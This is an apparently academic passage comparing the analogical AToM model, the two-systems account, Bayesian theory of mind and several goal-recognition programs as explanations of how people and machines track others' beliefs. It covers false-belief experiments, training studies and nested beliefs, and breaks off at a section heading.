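In the simulation, a program uses the same rules to give a shallow answer under a tight limit and a fuller one under a looser limit. Apperly and Butterfill had argued that one system could not be both efficient and flexible. AToM partly answers their argument, because its effort is adjustable and its descriptions can contain full beliefs. But the simulation provides little evidence about efficiency, because a program with two memories has almost nothing to search.

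An adjustable limit would also be useful in machines. In a companion paper, *Should Agents Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?* (2022), Rabkina and McFate make the same proposal for artificial agents that work in teams with people.

The simulation is very limited evidence about people. Rabkina and McFate call it a proof of concept. They wrote the description, the memories and the facts about the world by hand, for one scenario, and did not compare the results with human responses. The memories also guaranteed that the two runs would differ. The memory that contained a belief became the best match only after the missing cup was added to the description, so a model limited to one retrieval could not have used it. Because the full run stopped after two retrievals, it does not show that more effort keeps improving the answer.

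Rabkina and McFate also left out distractors, memories that resemble the scene but support a different conclusion. They expect unrelated memories to have no effect and closely related ones to change the model's conclusion. For example, if the model had a memory of someone making tea, it would infer that Sam wants tea.

A different distractor could lead the model to an explanation that includes no false belief. Suppose the observer also remembers a teammate who walked to the kitchen without a cup to fetch lunch. Once the description includes the missing cup, this memory may match Sam's situation at least as well as the memory of the observer's own mistake. It conflicts with nothing, so the model would accept the reasonable guess that Sam is going to get lunch.

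Research on human memory suggests that this is a serious limitation. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which people read about a situation and had to argue a point by comparing it with something else. Each situation had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of people used the film, compared with 30% when it did not. People often fail to recall a useful case even when they know it well, so a realistic AToM would sometimes miss the memory that explains Sam's behaviour, and more retrievals would not always find it.

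The check against the world also has a weakness, because AToM accepts an inference if it finds no evidence against it, even if it finds none in its favour. If someone had refilled the cupboard that morning without the observer knowing, the model would still predict that Sam will be surprised. People make such mistakes too, so this may be realistic. But each additional round adds detail to the account of Sam's mind without necessarily making it more accurate.

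Rabkina and McFate acknowledge that AToM has depended on hand-built memories or training data from particular domains. They suggest that large generative neural networks could supply more realistic ones. This would also make it harder for the modeller to choose memories that lead to the right answer.

### False beliefs in the first round

Rabkina and McFate say that the efficient system in the two-systems account does not explicitly encode mental states. This description is true of full beliefs but omits registrations, the "belief-like states" that, in Apperly and Butterfill's account, let the system pass some false-belief tasks.

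AToM's single-retrieval run has no equivalent, because it inferred a goal from an action without recording anything Sam had seen. An observer of the melon experiment who started from an equally bare description would probably expect the actor to reach for the slice wherever it was. So the single-retrieval run resembles adults' failures to consider what a speaker can see, but it does not produce the quick responses to false beliefs that the efficient system is supposed to explain.

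How damaging this is depends on whether people have such responses. The evidence from where infants and adults look has become much weaker. Low and colleagues also cite an experiment that measured hand movements. Adults saw a ball and a cube disappear behind two screens while a bystander acquired a false belief about where they were. Some participants had to move a computer mouse to the ball, and their paths bent towards where the bystander thought it was, although this belief was irrelevant to their task. Other participants, told to keep track of beliefs, moved more slowly when the bystander believed something different from them, but their paths did not bend.

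A one-process theorist can explain the second group's straight, slow movements by supposing that its members worked out the bystander's belief before moving. The bent paths are harder to explain, because an outdated location would have to affect the hand almost immediately, and nothing in the single-retrieval run would make that happen.

AToM could track false beliefs in one round if the first description included what people had seen. For Maxi's chocolate, that description might contain `(lastSaw Maxi chocolate cupboard)`. A memory of the flatmate looking for her keys would contain `(lastSaw flatmate keys hook)` and `(searches flatmate hook)`. Matching the two cases gives `(searches Maxi cupboard)`, the right answer, without any mention of belief. Rabkina and McFate allow for this, since they say only that quick descriptions do not *necessarily* include beliefs.

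This repair would bring the two accounts much closer together, because it would require a record of what each person last saw and where, and keeping that record is most of what the efficient system does. The accounts would then differ mainly over whether the observer makes a prediction from the record by applying a fixed rule or by recalling a similar case.

Maxi's story also shows a problem with starting a second round only when something contradicts the first guess. In the kitchen, the first guess failed immediately because anyone could see that Sam had no cup. An observer of Maxi might recall that people who want chocolate go to where it is, and infer that he will go to the drawer. Nothing contradicts this until he comes back and opens the cupboard, which is too late for a prediction. The loop would stop after one round with the answer a three-year-old would give, even if its limit allowed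 many more rounds.

A more detailed memory could prevent this. If the observer recalled someone who went to a drawer *because she had seen chocolate go into it*, the observer would infer that Maxi had seen the chocolate go into the drawer. But Maxi was outside, and this contradiction would start a second round. For an ordinary false-belief task, then, the contents of the first memory matter as much as the effort available. Rabkina and McFate present the contradiction as the trigger they chose for this simulation, so a later version could use others, such as a direct question about what Maxi thinks.

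The existing trigger does help explain one earlier result. After watching Ed, the children bet confidently on the wrong slide, as one would expect of a reasoner that accepts its first answer when nothing contradicts it. But AToM does not explain why the same children looked at the correct slide, or why responses to the two-coloured robot were fast and correct.

### The checker and the executive

Several parts of AToM's loop do no matching. One compares inferences with the world, another edits the description, and an "executive" outside the model sets the limit based on available attention and memory. Rabkina states that processes other than matching evaluate the inferences. In *An Analogical Model of Pretense*, which models how children treat a banana as a telephone, Rabkina and Forbus (2022) leave open whether evaluation involves another round of matching or a different kind of reasoning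 about conflicts. They assume that evaluating and accepting inferences takes effort.

AToM could therefore be called a two-systems account on a loose definition of "system", since one system recalls and matches automatically and another deliberately checks the results. But Apperly and Butterfill's two systems both track what other people believe, each in its own terms, whereas AToM's checker does not track anyone's beliefs. It would work the same way if the observer were comparing a cell with a city. Gentner treats this kind of evaluation as a normal stage of reasoning by analogy, and Rabkina and McFate did not add it to fix a problem in a theory about minds.

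The checker also avoids Doherty's objection to Leslie's selection processor, because it requires no information about what Sam is likely to believe. It only has to detect that Sam is expected to have a cup and does not have one.

It is less clear how the checker would find the relevant facts outside a simulation. Sometimes the observer knows from the inference what to look for. If Sam should be carrying a cup, she can look at Sam's hands. But if Sam emptied the cupboard that morning, he is unlikely to believe that there are cups in the kitchen, and the observer will reject that inference only if she happens to think of the emptied cupboard. The unlimited search that made full belief reasoning so demanding has then moved from drawing inferences to checking them. Rabkina and McFate avoided this problem by writing down the one relevant fact themselves.

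Editing the description can be complicated too. In research on analogy, re-representation often means rewording two facts so that they match. For example, buying a book and taking a book are different relations, but both involve obtaining one. Yan, Forbus and Gentner's *A theory of rerepresentation in analogical matching* divides the work into detecting an opportunity, generating suggestions from a library of general methods, and controlling which to pursue. AToM does something much simpler and just adds the conflicting fact. A model that had to handle many kinds of conflict would probably need more of these components, and more of its intelligence would lie outside the matching process.

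Brain injuries could provide a test that does not depend on the definition of a system. In AToM, slow reasoning is repeated quick reasoning, so damage to recall and matching should impair both kinds, while damage to the executive could leave someone with only quick tracking. If the two systems are separate, an injury could also remove quick tracking and spare slow reasoning about beliefs. A patient with that pattern would be strong evidence against AToM, unless the patient used some other strategy to answer questions about beliefs.

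### Where the predictions differ

Rabkina and McFate predict that people will be slower and less accurate when a situation's structure differs from anything they have experienced. A high-school student should find it harder to predict what a teacher is thinking when handing back a paper than what an employee is thinking when receiving an annual review, because the student has never taught. Children's failures should also be uneven, since even a young child might work out what one person thinks about another's thoughts if the situation closely matches her own experience.

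Apperly and Butterfill also expect experience to have some effect, since practice can make slow reasoning fast. But they predict that the limits of registration will not depend on what a person has learned, or on how much general memory and attention she has. Since both accounts allow that familiarity can help, the useful comparison is whether it lets quick responses take account of features that a registration leaves out.

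Low and colleagues report that once children pass spoken false-belief tasks, they do so across many topics and formats. This seems to count against uneven failures, but many of these tasks share a structure in which someone misses a change and then acts on old information. AToM would also predict that children do about equally well on tasks this similar. A better test would give children with different experiences tasks that require the same understanding of belief but have different structures.

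A second task is hard to use as a test because it should impair slow reasoning on both accounts. AToM implies that an observer under load will use fewer rounds, so she should still infer goals but miss mistaken beliefs. The two-systems account implies that she will still track outdated locations. But Low and colleagues allow that some parts of efficient tracking may use working memory, because a second task has disrupted where people look in false-belief tasks. Only continued tracking of outdated locations under heavy load would therefore clearly distinguish the accounts.

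The contrast is sharper when the false belief is about an object's identity. Low and colleagues describe an experiment in which toddlers could help an adult who was struggling to open a box. She had watched a toy that looked like a rabbit go into the box. The experimenters then turned it into a carrot, either in front of her or while she was away, and she watched the carrot move to a second box. If she had missed the change, she should have thought the rabbit was still in the first box, and the toddlers could have helped by opening the second. Most opened the first box whether or not she had seen the change. When the task involved only the toy's location, toddlers did respond differently to true and false beliefs.

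Both AToM and a strict limit on what toddlers can represent would explain this result. To understand the adult's mistake, a child has to add that the rabbit and the carrot are the same toy and that the adult does not know this, which might take more rounds than a toddler can manage. The accounts predict different results once children have had plenty of experience with toys that change shape. In AToM, a close enough memory could bring the answer to mind in one round. In the two-systems account, practice might make particular cases fast, but quick responses to new kinds of disguise should still be wrong.

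The accounts also differ over how learning spreads. In AToM, learning from one case helps children with another to the extent that the two align. Rabkina, McFate and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Computational Analogical Theory of Mind*, used an earlier version of AToM to model a training study. In that study, children who heard closely matching stories improved on several kinds of false-belief task, while children who heard less similar stories improved reliably only on the kind they had practised.

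On the two-systems account, children who have learned what a belief is should be able to apply the idea widely. Low and colleagues cite evidence that four-year-olds begin to understand mistakes about identity when they begin to pass ordinary false-belief tasks. This favours a general concept of belief over memories of particular episodes, although AToM's merged memories could also become general enough to cover both kinds of task. In the long-term study that both sides cite, early success predicted later success only on the task about location, which fits narrower learning.

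Rabkina and McFate state the predictions about novelty and familiarity in the table below. The other AToM predictions follow from how the model works.

| | One process (AToM) | Two systems | Result that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novelty** | People are slower and less accurate when a situation's structure is unlike anything they remember. | Quick tracking works in new situations if it is clear who encountered which object and where. | Whether people quickly track an outdated location in a situation with an unfamiliar structure |
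| **Familiarity** | Success is uneven and depends on experience, so even young children may handle complex cases that they know well. | Practice can make slow reasoning fast in particular cases but does not remove the limits of registration. | Whether experience lets quick responses handle new examples of something a registration leaves out |
| **Load** | A second task reduces the number of rounds, so people still infer goals but miss mistaken beliefs. | Quick tracking of outdated locations largely survives, while reasoning about full beliefs suffers. | Whether outdated locations still affect quick responses under heavy load |
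| **Mistaken identity** | There is no fixed limit. Success depends on the description, the memories available and the number of rounds. | Quick responses follow the actual object and ignore the mistake, even when considered answers are right. | Whether quick responses to new disguises improve after experience with other disguises |
| **Transfer** | Learning spreads most easily between tasks with the same structure. | Once children understand belief, they can apply the idea to many topics and kinds of task. | Whether training spreads to a false-belief task with a very different structure |

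## Other models that use one procedure for easy and hard cases

Rabkina and McFate built the single reasoner in their kitchen simulation to give either a shallow answer or a fuller one, so models built for other purposes are a better guide to how much one procedure can do. Earlier versions of AToM recognised the goals of artificial agents and simulated how children learn about false beliefs. Other groups have studied similar questions with a different matching program or with probability theory.

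### Learning from three stories

On the two-systems account, children begin to answer false-belief questions correctly because a flexible system develops. In AToM, the same change has to come from a process that children already have. Bach, whose theory AToM implements, argued in *A Unified Account of General Learning Mechanisms* that children grasp the concept of belief by comparing events and gradually aligning their shared structure.

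If so, stories that are easy to align should teach children more than stories that are not. Hoyos, Horton and Gentner (2015), in *Analogical comparison aids false belief understanding in preschoolers*, tested this with 80 four- and five-year-olds who had not passed all three of these tests:

- **Contents:** A cookie box turns out to hold grass. What would someone who has never looked inside think is in it?
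- **Stated belief:** The experimenter says where another child wrongly thinks something is. Where will that child look for it?
- **Location:** Someone moves an object while its owner is away, as in the story of Maxi.

Each child then heard three short stories about closed containers. In the first two, the character guessed the contents correctly. In the last, a girl thought a crayon box held crayons, but it held rocks. One group heard closely matching stories, in which a girl looked at a cereal box, a Lego box and then the crayon box. The other group heard about a girl with a shoebox and a boy with a juice can before the same crayon story, and the wording and pictures varied more.

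The children who heard closely matching stories afterwards passed an average of 0.75 more of the three tests than before, and improved on all three kinds. The other group gained 0.23 and improved reliably only on the contents test, which resembled the stories. Hoyos's later dissertation, *The Role of Analogical Comparison in Theory of Mind Development*, reports further experiments in which comparing true and false beliefs helped children. Those who spontaneously talked about mental states gained more from training. This fits the idea that children learn by aligning descriptions, since a child who already describes people as thinking things has more to align.

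Rabkina and colleagues gave AToM simplified versions of the same stories. The model merged two stories if their match score was above 0.01. It received feedback when it matched a false-belief story with a true-belief one. If that mistaken match was about as strong as the last correct one, the feedback counted as a surprise, and the model searched its long-term memory for a better match.

| | Closely matching stories | Less similar stories |
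|---|---|---|
| **Match between the two true-belief stories** | 0.075 | 0.0014 |
| **Match between the false-belief story and an earlier one** | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| **What the model did after feedback** | Searched long-term memory | Stored the story separately |
| **Tests it could then answer** | Stated belief or location, depending on the memory it found | Contents |
| **Children's average gain, out of 3** | 0.75 | 0.23 |

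The model's long-term memory held episodes such as a magician seeming to put a ball into a hat that turns out to be empty. Merging such an episode with the crayon story produced something general enough to help with a new kind of test. Few of the children improved by more than one test, which fits a model whose improvement depends on the particular memory it retrieves.

The simulation explains why similar stories helped children with tests they had not practised. But Rabkina and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, and they checked by hand whether any of the model's inferences could answer each question. The less similar stories helped the model only because of their order. A true-belief story matched the contents test just as well as the crayon story, but the model used the crayon story because it was the most recent.

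Because of this dependence on order, AToM predicted that neither group would improve if the false-belief story came first. Rabkina reports that follow-up experiments confirmed this, though the source is a personal communication from Hoyos. A correct prediction is better evidence for a model than a fit to results the modellers already knew. AToM also predicts that children who heard closely matching stories will remember what they learned for longer.

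### Learning from "the boy said"

Children can also improve at false-belief tasks by practising sentences that report what someone said. In a study by Hale and Tager-Flusberg, four-year-olds watched a boy doll kiss Big Bird and heard, "The boy said, 'I kissed Grover.'" The experimenter then pointed out the difference between what the boy said and what he did. Other children practised sentences such as "Bert hugged the girl who jumped up and down." Each group heard eight stories over two sessions. On false-belief tests a few days later, the children who had practised sentences about what someone said scored about 4.5 out of 6, while the others scored about 1.

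Rabkina, McFate and Forbus (2018), in *Bootstrapping from Language in the Analogical Theory of Mind Model*, trained AToM on similar material. It made the intended inference on every test after training on the sentences about what the boy said, but produced no inference after training on those about Bert. "The boy said…" puts one statement inside another, and the feedback shows that the inner statement conflicts with what happened. A false belief has the same structure, with a belief inside a description of reality that contradicts it. The sentence about Bert and the girl has no inner statement of this kind, so AToM could not align it with the tests.

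The model had an easier task than the children. Rabkina and colleagues had already put the relevant belief into the model's description of each test, and they counted an answer as correct if the model inferred that this belief contradicted reality. The model did not have to work out what a person believed or where they would look. The simulation suggests how children might learn that a belief can be false, but not how they work out which false belief someone has.

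Rabkina also searched 32 collections of recorded everyday conversations for a link between these sentences and false-belief understanding. The share of children's sentences that contained a clause like the one after "said" rose steadily between 22 and 38 months, then levelled off at about 8%, shortly before the age at which most children begin to pass false-belief tasks. This timing is consistent with a link, but many other abilities also develop in those years.

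Neither training study distinguishes the one-process account from the two-system account, because both studies concern how children answer questions. The flexible system could learn by analogy while something else guides where children look.

### Does another retrieval help?

In *Analogical Reasoning for Intent Recognition and Action Prediction in Multi-Agent Systems*, Rabkina and Forbus (2019) also used AToM to interpret the behaviour of artificial agents, which makes it possible to count how often it is right. They used analogy to infer which agents were cooperating in a game where three hunters move around a small grid. Any hunter can catch a hare alone, but it takes at least two to catch a stag, which is worth more.

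AToM classified each pair of hunters in nine games as cooperating or not. It was right 77% of the time after one move, 81% after two and 96% after three. Rabkina found no statistically significant difference between these scores and those of human observers or a model based on probability. However, 18 of the 27 pairs did not cooperate, so a program that always answered "not cooperating" would have scored 67%.

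A larger set of 120 games provides the most direct test of whether a further retrieval improves the answer. AToM had to identify whether each hunter meant to hunt alone or to cooperate with one of the other two, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. With one retrieval, its average scores ranged from 44% to 79%, depending on the map and the number of moves it was given. Rabkina then had the model infer what each hunter assumed about the others, add these assumptions to its description and search memory again, but accuracy did not improve (p = 0.92).

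Despite this result, extra rounds may still help, but probably only if they bring in information that the first round missed. In the kitchen, the new fact came from looking at Sam, who had no cup. In the hunting game, AToM inferred the new facts from the same stored cases that it then used to make its final judgement, so those facts may have added little information.

AToM also did well with a single retrieval on a harder task. In the video game Minecraft, an agent called Alex gathered ingredients and made food, and AToM had to work out which food Alex was trying to obtain. Rabkina compared AToM with PANDA-REC, a program that searches for a plan that would produce the observed actions.

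| Information available | AToM | PANDA-REC |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's own plan | 92% | 100% |
| The actions Alex carried out | 90% | 63% |
| Only what an outside observer could see | 88% | 63% |
| Knowledge of Alex's actions, tested on what an outside observer could see | 90% | 30% |

A guess weighted towards the most common goals would be right about 23% of the time. PANDA-REC needed the observed actions to fit a plan exactly, while AToM could use a partial match. *Recognizing Goals of Uninspectable Agents* (2020) describes the same pattern. Using partial matches is a strength of analogy for an observer who can't see into another agent's mind, but it does not depend on repeating the process.

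A later program, RAGeR, does repeat it. The *RAGeR* project page describes a method of chaining analogies together, which its developers have also used for general reasoning unrelated to minds. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) used Minecraft and a disaster-management simulation to compare RAGeR with PANDA-Rec and with Elexir-MCTS, which treats a series of actions rather like a sentence to parse.

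None of the three programs was best throughout. PANDA-Rec did well when it had access to the observed agent's plans, and Elexir-MCTS did better when it had less access. All three became less accurate when observations were missing or wrong, but RAGeR's accuracy fell most slowly. Because the programs differ in many ways, these comparisons do not show that repeated retrieval made RAGeR more robust. Rabkina's comparison in the hunting game better isolates the effect of another retrieval, and it showed no benefit.

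### Apes and children in the same model

A different matching program gives some independent support to the idea of one procedure. *Computational Comparison of Children and Apes on a Non-Verbal False Belief Task* (Ciraolo, O'Hanlon and Doumas, 2014) used DORA, a model that learns relations by comparing examples, to simulate an experiment by Call and Tomasello. In the experiment, a reward was in one of two boxes, and a helper who had seen where it went marked that box. In the crucial trials, someone swapped the boxes while the helper was not watching, so she marked the wrong one. Chimpanzees, orangutans and children saw the swap and then had to choose a box.

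Ciraolo and colleagues kept the matching process the same and changed the descriptions it worked from:

| Subjects | What the model's descriptions contained | Correct choices by the subjects | Correct choices by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes | Features of the boxes, such as a mark or a reward seen going in | 11% | 0% |
| Four-year-olds | A relation between marking a box and choosing it, which the model refined over several trials | 38% | 41% |
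| Five-year-olds | A rule that someone who does not know will be inaccurate | 79% on the first trial | 100% |

The apes and the model with the simplest descriptions both did well on easier versions of the task. The model chose the box where it had seen the reward go or, if it had not seen this, the marked box, which is a good strategy unless the helper makes a mistake. The results show how richer descriptions could change behaviour without a different procedure.

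But Ciraolo and colleagues supplied DORA with the descriptions. They argue that DORA could learn them, and other work on DORA makes this plausible, but the simulation did not test whether it could learn the descriptions of the helper's knowledge. The version for five-year-olds already contained the rule and the fact that the helper did not know, which is most of the solution. A two-systems theorist could accept the simulation and still ask whether the simple and rich descriptions come from separate systems.

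### Bayesian theory of mind

Another family of models uses probability instead of remembered cases. Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed, treats understanding someone as planning in reverse. A planner starts with what someone wants and believes and works out what she should do. The observer starts with what she does and works out which wants and beliefs would make it likely. The rule is:

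P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The left side is the probability that someone has a particular belief and desire, given what she did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies how likely that belief and desire were before she acted by how likely the action would be if she had them. Dividing each result by the total for all combinations of belief and desire makes the probabilities add up to 1.

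For example, suppose the melon slice is in the yellow box, and an observer isn't sure whether the actor saw it move there from the green one. He thinks there is a 70% chance that she saw it move and a 30% chance that she still believes it is in the green box. He also thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants the slice and a 20% chance that she wants an empty box to put something in. She then reaches into the green box.

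| What she wants | Where she thinks the slice is | Probability before the reach | Chance of reaching into the green box | Probability after the reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | Green box | 24% | 90% | 53% |
| The slice | Yellow box | 56% | 10% | 14% |
| An empty box | Green box | 6% | 10% | 1% |
| An empty box | Yellow box | 14% | 90% | 31% |

In the top row, 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216. The four products add up to 0.404, and 0.216 is about 53% of that. The two rows in which she thinks the slice is in the green box now total 55%, up from 30%, so the observer thinks it more likely than not that she has a false belief.

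The chances of 90% and 10% allow for people sometimes acting in ways that do not serve their goals. Many models set the probability of an action proportional to exp(βU), where U is the action's usefulness and β is how reliably people choose useful actions. If the right box has a usefulness of 1 and the wrong one 0, then β = 2.2 gives 90% and 10%. With β = 0, people would choose at random.

Models that assume people are nearly rational treat their mistakes as random, but many mistakes are systematic. Some newer programs learn from behaviour instead. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) found that learning to imitate agents helped a program recognise the goals of agents with systematic biases. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) trained programs to adapt quickly when the possible goals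 or the environment change. Such training can shift much of the effort to before the observer has to judge, as practice does for people.

### Making the calculation cheaper

An observer can save work by considering fewer possibilities. Suppose he assumes that the actor knows whatever he knows, and so thinks the slice is in the yellow box. This halves the work, because only two rows of the table remain, one for each thing she might want. Applying the same rule to those rows gives a 69% chance that she wants an empty box and a 31% chance that she wants the slice, so he infers an odd desire when she actually has a false belief.

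The smaller calculation also produces the three-year-old's mistake, without a second rule. Before the actor moves, an observer who assumes that she knows where the slice is and probably wants it will expect her to reach into the yellow box.

An observer could also save effort by sampling, which means drawing a few possibilities at random, with likelier ones coming up more often, instead of calculating all the probabilities. Researchers have suggested that people approximate Bayesian reasoning with a small number of samples. An observer who drew one sample from the full table would conclude 55% of the time that the actor thinks the slice is in the green box, and one who drew hundreds would get close to the true probabilities.

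The youngest children in the pooled data of Wellman and colleagues were consistently wrong. Taking only a few samples from an adult's set of possibilities would not explain this, because it would make their answers erratic. The children would have to leave out the right possibility or think it very unlikely.

Noah Goodman and colleagues built models of children before and after they pass false-belief tasks. Both models relate a person's actions to her beliefs and desires, but only the model of children who pass includes whether she saw the object move. Pham, Bonawitz and Gopnik, in *Seeing who sees*, reasoned that drawing attention to whether she saw it move should help children who are close to passing, even if it makes the story more complicated.

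Sixty-two children, aged 38 to 65 months, heard a story in which someone moved Sally and Billy's toy from a basket to a box. Either Sally was away while Billy watched, or both were away. When only Sally was away, 65% of the children correctly predicted where both characters would look, compared with 39% when both were away (p = 0.04). If children failed only because the task made too many demands on them, the version with only Sally away should have been harder, because they had to keep track of two different beliefs.

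Part of the gap may have come from a habit of sending the two characters to different places. Nearly half the children did this when both characters were away, and it always gave them one wrong answer. When Billy had stayed, the same habit could lead to two right answers, but it did not determine which character went where. Of the 25 children who sent the characters to different places in that version, about 20 got it right, so most of them seem to have considered who had seen the move.

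### Simple models and full ones

Adding possibilities makes a Bayesian model more flexible, but it can also make its predictions worse. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, compared simpler and fuller models on the behaviour of real people. "Satisficing" means settling for something good enough. They had 122 people steer a figure through mazes to an exit, and collected 687 completed paths. The amount that people could see varied:

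- **Everything visible:** They saw the whole maze and one exit.
- **Hidden colours:** They saw the maze and four exits but had to find the one with the right colour, which stayed hidden until the exit came into view.
- **Hidden maze:** They saw the exit but only up to three squares of maze around them.

The models predicted each step from the steps before it. The simplest assumed that the person knew the whole maze and which exit was which, and inferred only which of four exits she wanted. The full model also allowed for 24 arrangements of the colours and for her knowing or not knowing the maze, making 4 × 24 × 2 = 192 combinations. Even this drastically simplified the problem, because if someone could have any belief about which of the maze's 260 squares were walls, there would be 2²⁶⁰, or about 2 × 10⁷⁸, possibilities.

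Pöppel and Kopp also tried a model that switches between simple models. It starts with the simplest assumptions and adds up how surprising each step is. Once the total passes a threshold, it compares how well three simple models explain the path so far and continues with the best. The threshold then rises by half, so that the model does not keep repeating the comparison.

| Model | What it tries to infer | Average surprise (lower is better) | Average computing time |
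|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | The exit the person wants | 47.8 | 1.2 ms |
| Hidden colours | The exit, and where she thinks each colour is | 49.0 | 1.5 ms |
| Hidden maze | The exit, assuming that she expects unseen squares to be open | 45.6 | 1.4 ms |
| Full | All of these together | 43.7 | 33.2 ms |
| Switching | Uses one of the first three at a time | 34.2 | 2.6 ms |

The full model did better overall than any single simple one, but not in every condition. When people could see everything, the simplest model had an average surprise of 13.8 (lower is better), compared with 29.1 for the full model. The full model gave some weight to so many possible states of mind that it rarely made a confident prediction. When the colours were hidden, the simplest model made confident mistakes, and its average surprise was 75.4, compared with 48.9 for the full model.

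The switching model was more accurate on average than the full one and about 13 times faster. Pöppel and Kopp note that it has the same total surprise as the simple model it ends up using, so the total appears to leave out its poor predictions before a switch and somewhat overstate its accuracy. When the colours were hidden, the switching model's advantage over the full model was negligible (48.8 against 48.9).

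This demonstrates the difference between fast and slow reasoning better than the kitchen simulation does, because it used hundreds of real paths and measured computing time. It still provides little evidence about how people understand one another, because the people in the mazes were being observed and no human observer predicted their steps. The results show that starting with one's own view and reconsidering after a surprise would be a sensible strategy, but they don't show that people use it.

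The switching model is also hard to classify. It looks like one process because each simple model applies the same rule to a different set of possibilities. But one could equally call it three specialised models and a controller that chooses between them.

Designers of artificial agents may want a similar range. Rabkina, Nakos and Forbus (2020), in *Anticipatory Thinking in Multi-Agent Environments*, point out that a zombie in Minecraft always attacks the nearest player, so an agent can predict it without considering beliefs. The agent might use a stereotype for an unfamiliar player and a detailed model for a friend. More detailed models take more work to keep up to date.

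### Where the effort goes

Other models attribute the difference between easy and hard cases to what an observer has to suppress or correct. Laura Hiatt and Greg Trafton built one in ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thinking. In their model, the effort comes from inhibiting candidate beliefs, much as in Leslie's theory. Pham and colleagues mention a neural network by Claire O'Loughlin and Paul Thagard that also passes false-belief tasks once it can inhibit the object's true location.

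Inhibition explains why young children so often give the true location, but Doherty's objection to Leslie applies here too, because an observer also has to know when to inhibit the true location. Children did better when the story of Sally and Billy required them to set aside the true location for one character and use it for the other. Better inhibition may be necessary, but an observer would also need some way of telling who has seen what.

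Constantine Nakos and colleagues instead proposed a model in which a listener first interprets a remark from her own point of view, then corrects the interpretation if it doesn't fit what the speaker can see. A listener who stopped too soon would make the mistakes that people made in the director task. The switching model also begins with the observer's own knowledge, and so does AToM if its first description leaves out what the other person has seen.

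These models differ on what makes a case hard. In a model based on inhibition, one's own knowledge should be harder to ignore when it is more vivid, even if there is nothing more to work out. In a Bayesian model that considers every possibility, the work should grow with the number of possibilities. In AToM, difficulty depends on how many retrievals it takes to find a good match. Evidence for one of these patterns would count against the other models as well as against the two-system account.

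Models that start with the observer's own view also do not explain the fast, correct responses to the two-coloured robot, because correcting a first impression should take time.

### Why the rule does not reveal the mechanism

Like minimal theory of mind, Bayesian theory of mind is a computational theory in Marr's sense, so it doesn't specify the mechanism. It is even compatible with the table of registrations. Suppose the observer of the melon assigns a probability of 1 to the actor believing that the slice is where she last encountered it. If she last encountered it in the green box and probably wants it, Bayes' rule and the table both predict that she will probably reach into the green box.

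The efficient system in the two-systems account could therefore be a Bayesian reasoner with very few possibilities, and the flexible system could be one with many. The same equation would describe both systems whether or not they shared a mechanism. A programmer could write one routine and run it on either a short or a long list of possibilities, or write a separate routine for each list. Given the same lists, both programs would return the same answers.

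Damaging part of a program could show whether it uses one shared routine or separate ones, as brain injuries might in people. Asking both kinds of question at once could also show this, since a shared routine might have to handle them in turn, while separate routines could run at the same time. A list of correct and incorrect answers would not show how the program works.

Computing time is more informative, but it also depends on details that the rule doesn't specify. Pöppel and Kopp's full model considered twice as many combinations as the model for hidden colours but took about 22 times as long. Much of the extra time went on calculating distances. A model that assumed the person knew the maze could calculate a distance once and store it. If the model assumed she was still discovering the maze, the distances changed with what she had seen and were harder to reuse. A brain that applied the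 same rule but stored different things could find different cases easy.

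## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

The people in the examples so far have mostly had first-order beliefs, which are about objects rather than other people's beliefs. In *Logic in the Lab*, Verbrugge (2013) defines zero-order reasoning as reasoning about facts in the world, and reasoning of order k + 1 as reasoning about someone's reasoning of order k. An observer who can work out first-order beliefs might therefore need only more time to work out higher-order ones, by repeating the same process.

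### A second person at the window

Suppose again that a watcher looks at the melon stage through a side window.

1. The actor hides the slice in the green box. She and the watcher can see each other.
2. The doors close, and the slice moves to the yellow box. The watcher sees it move. The actor sees it too, through a crack in the doors, but the watcher doesn't know about the crack. She can see him watching and knows that he can't see her.

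An observer who knows all this can work out the following beliefs:

| Order | Belief | Where the slice is, according to this belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | The actor thinks… | Yellow box |
| First | The watcher thinks… | Yellow box |
| Second | The actor thinks that the watcher thinks… | Yellow box |
| Second | The watcher thinks that the actor thinks… | Green box |
| Third | The actor thinks that the watcher thinks that the actor thinks… | Green box |
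| Third | The watcher thinks that the actor thinks that the watcher thinks… | Green box |

The last row is green because, as far as the watcher knows, the actor missed the move. So she should assume that he, too, thinks the slice is where she left it.

The actor and the watcher both correctly believe that the object is in the yellow box, but the watcher will be surprised when the actor reaches into it, because he is wrong about what the actor believes. A table of registrations cannot predict his surprise. It contains "yellow box" for both of them, and because each cell can hold only the place where someone registers an object, it cannot represent the watcher's belief about the actor's registration.

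A defender of registration could add a second table with a row for each ordered pair of people. Whenever the watcher sees the actor encounter the slice, the observer would write the slice's location in the watcher–actor row. This would give the right answer here, but it requires a new kind of encounter, in which one person encounters another person's encounter. Third-order beliefs would need a third table and another rule. The four principles of minimal theory of mind include nothing like this, so on the two-systems account, the flexible system presumably handles nested beliefs.

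One procedure can handle every order if it works on versions of the story instead:

1. Start with the whole story, including who saw each event and who knew that they saw it.
2. Take the first person named in the question and keep only the parts of the story that this person knows.
3. Treat the result as the whole story, and repeat the second step for the next person named.
4. When there are no names left, read off where the slice is.

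To find out where the watcher thinks the actor thinks the slice is, the observer first constructs the watcher's version of events, which includes the move but not the crack. In that version, the actor saw only the hiding, so the version he attributes to her contains only that event, and the slice is in the green box. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecToM, a method for language models that works this way.

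AToM needs no new rule either, because one of its statements can already contain another. An observer might record the hiding as `(saw watcher (saw actor (in slice greenBox)))`. In the simplified scoring used earlier, a complete match between two statements with this structure scores 19, while a match that leaves out the watcher scores 11. A memory with the same nesting will therefore be the best match if the observer has one. If she has only first-order memories, the best match may leave out the watcher, and she will then answer as though the question were only about the actor.

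### Counting the chains

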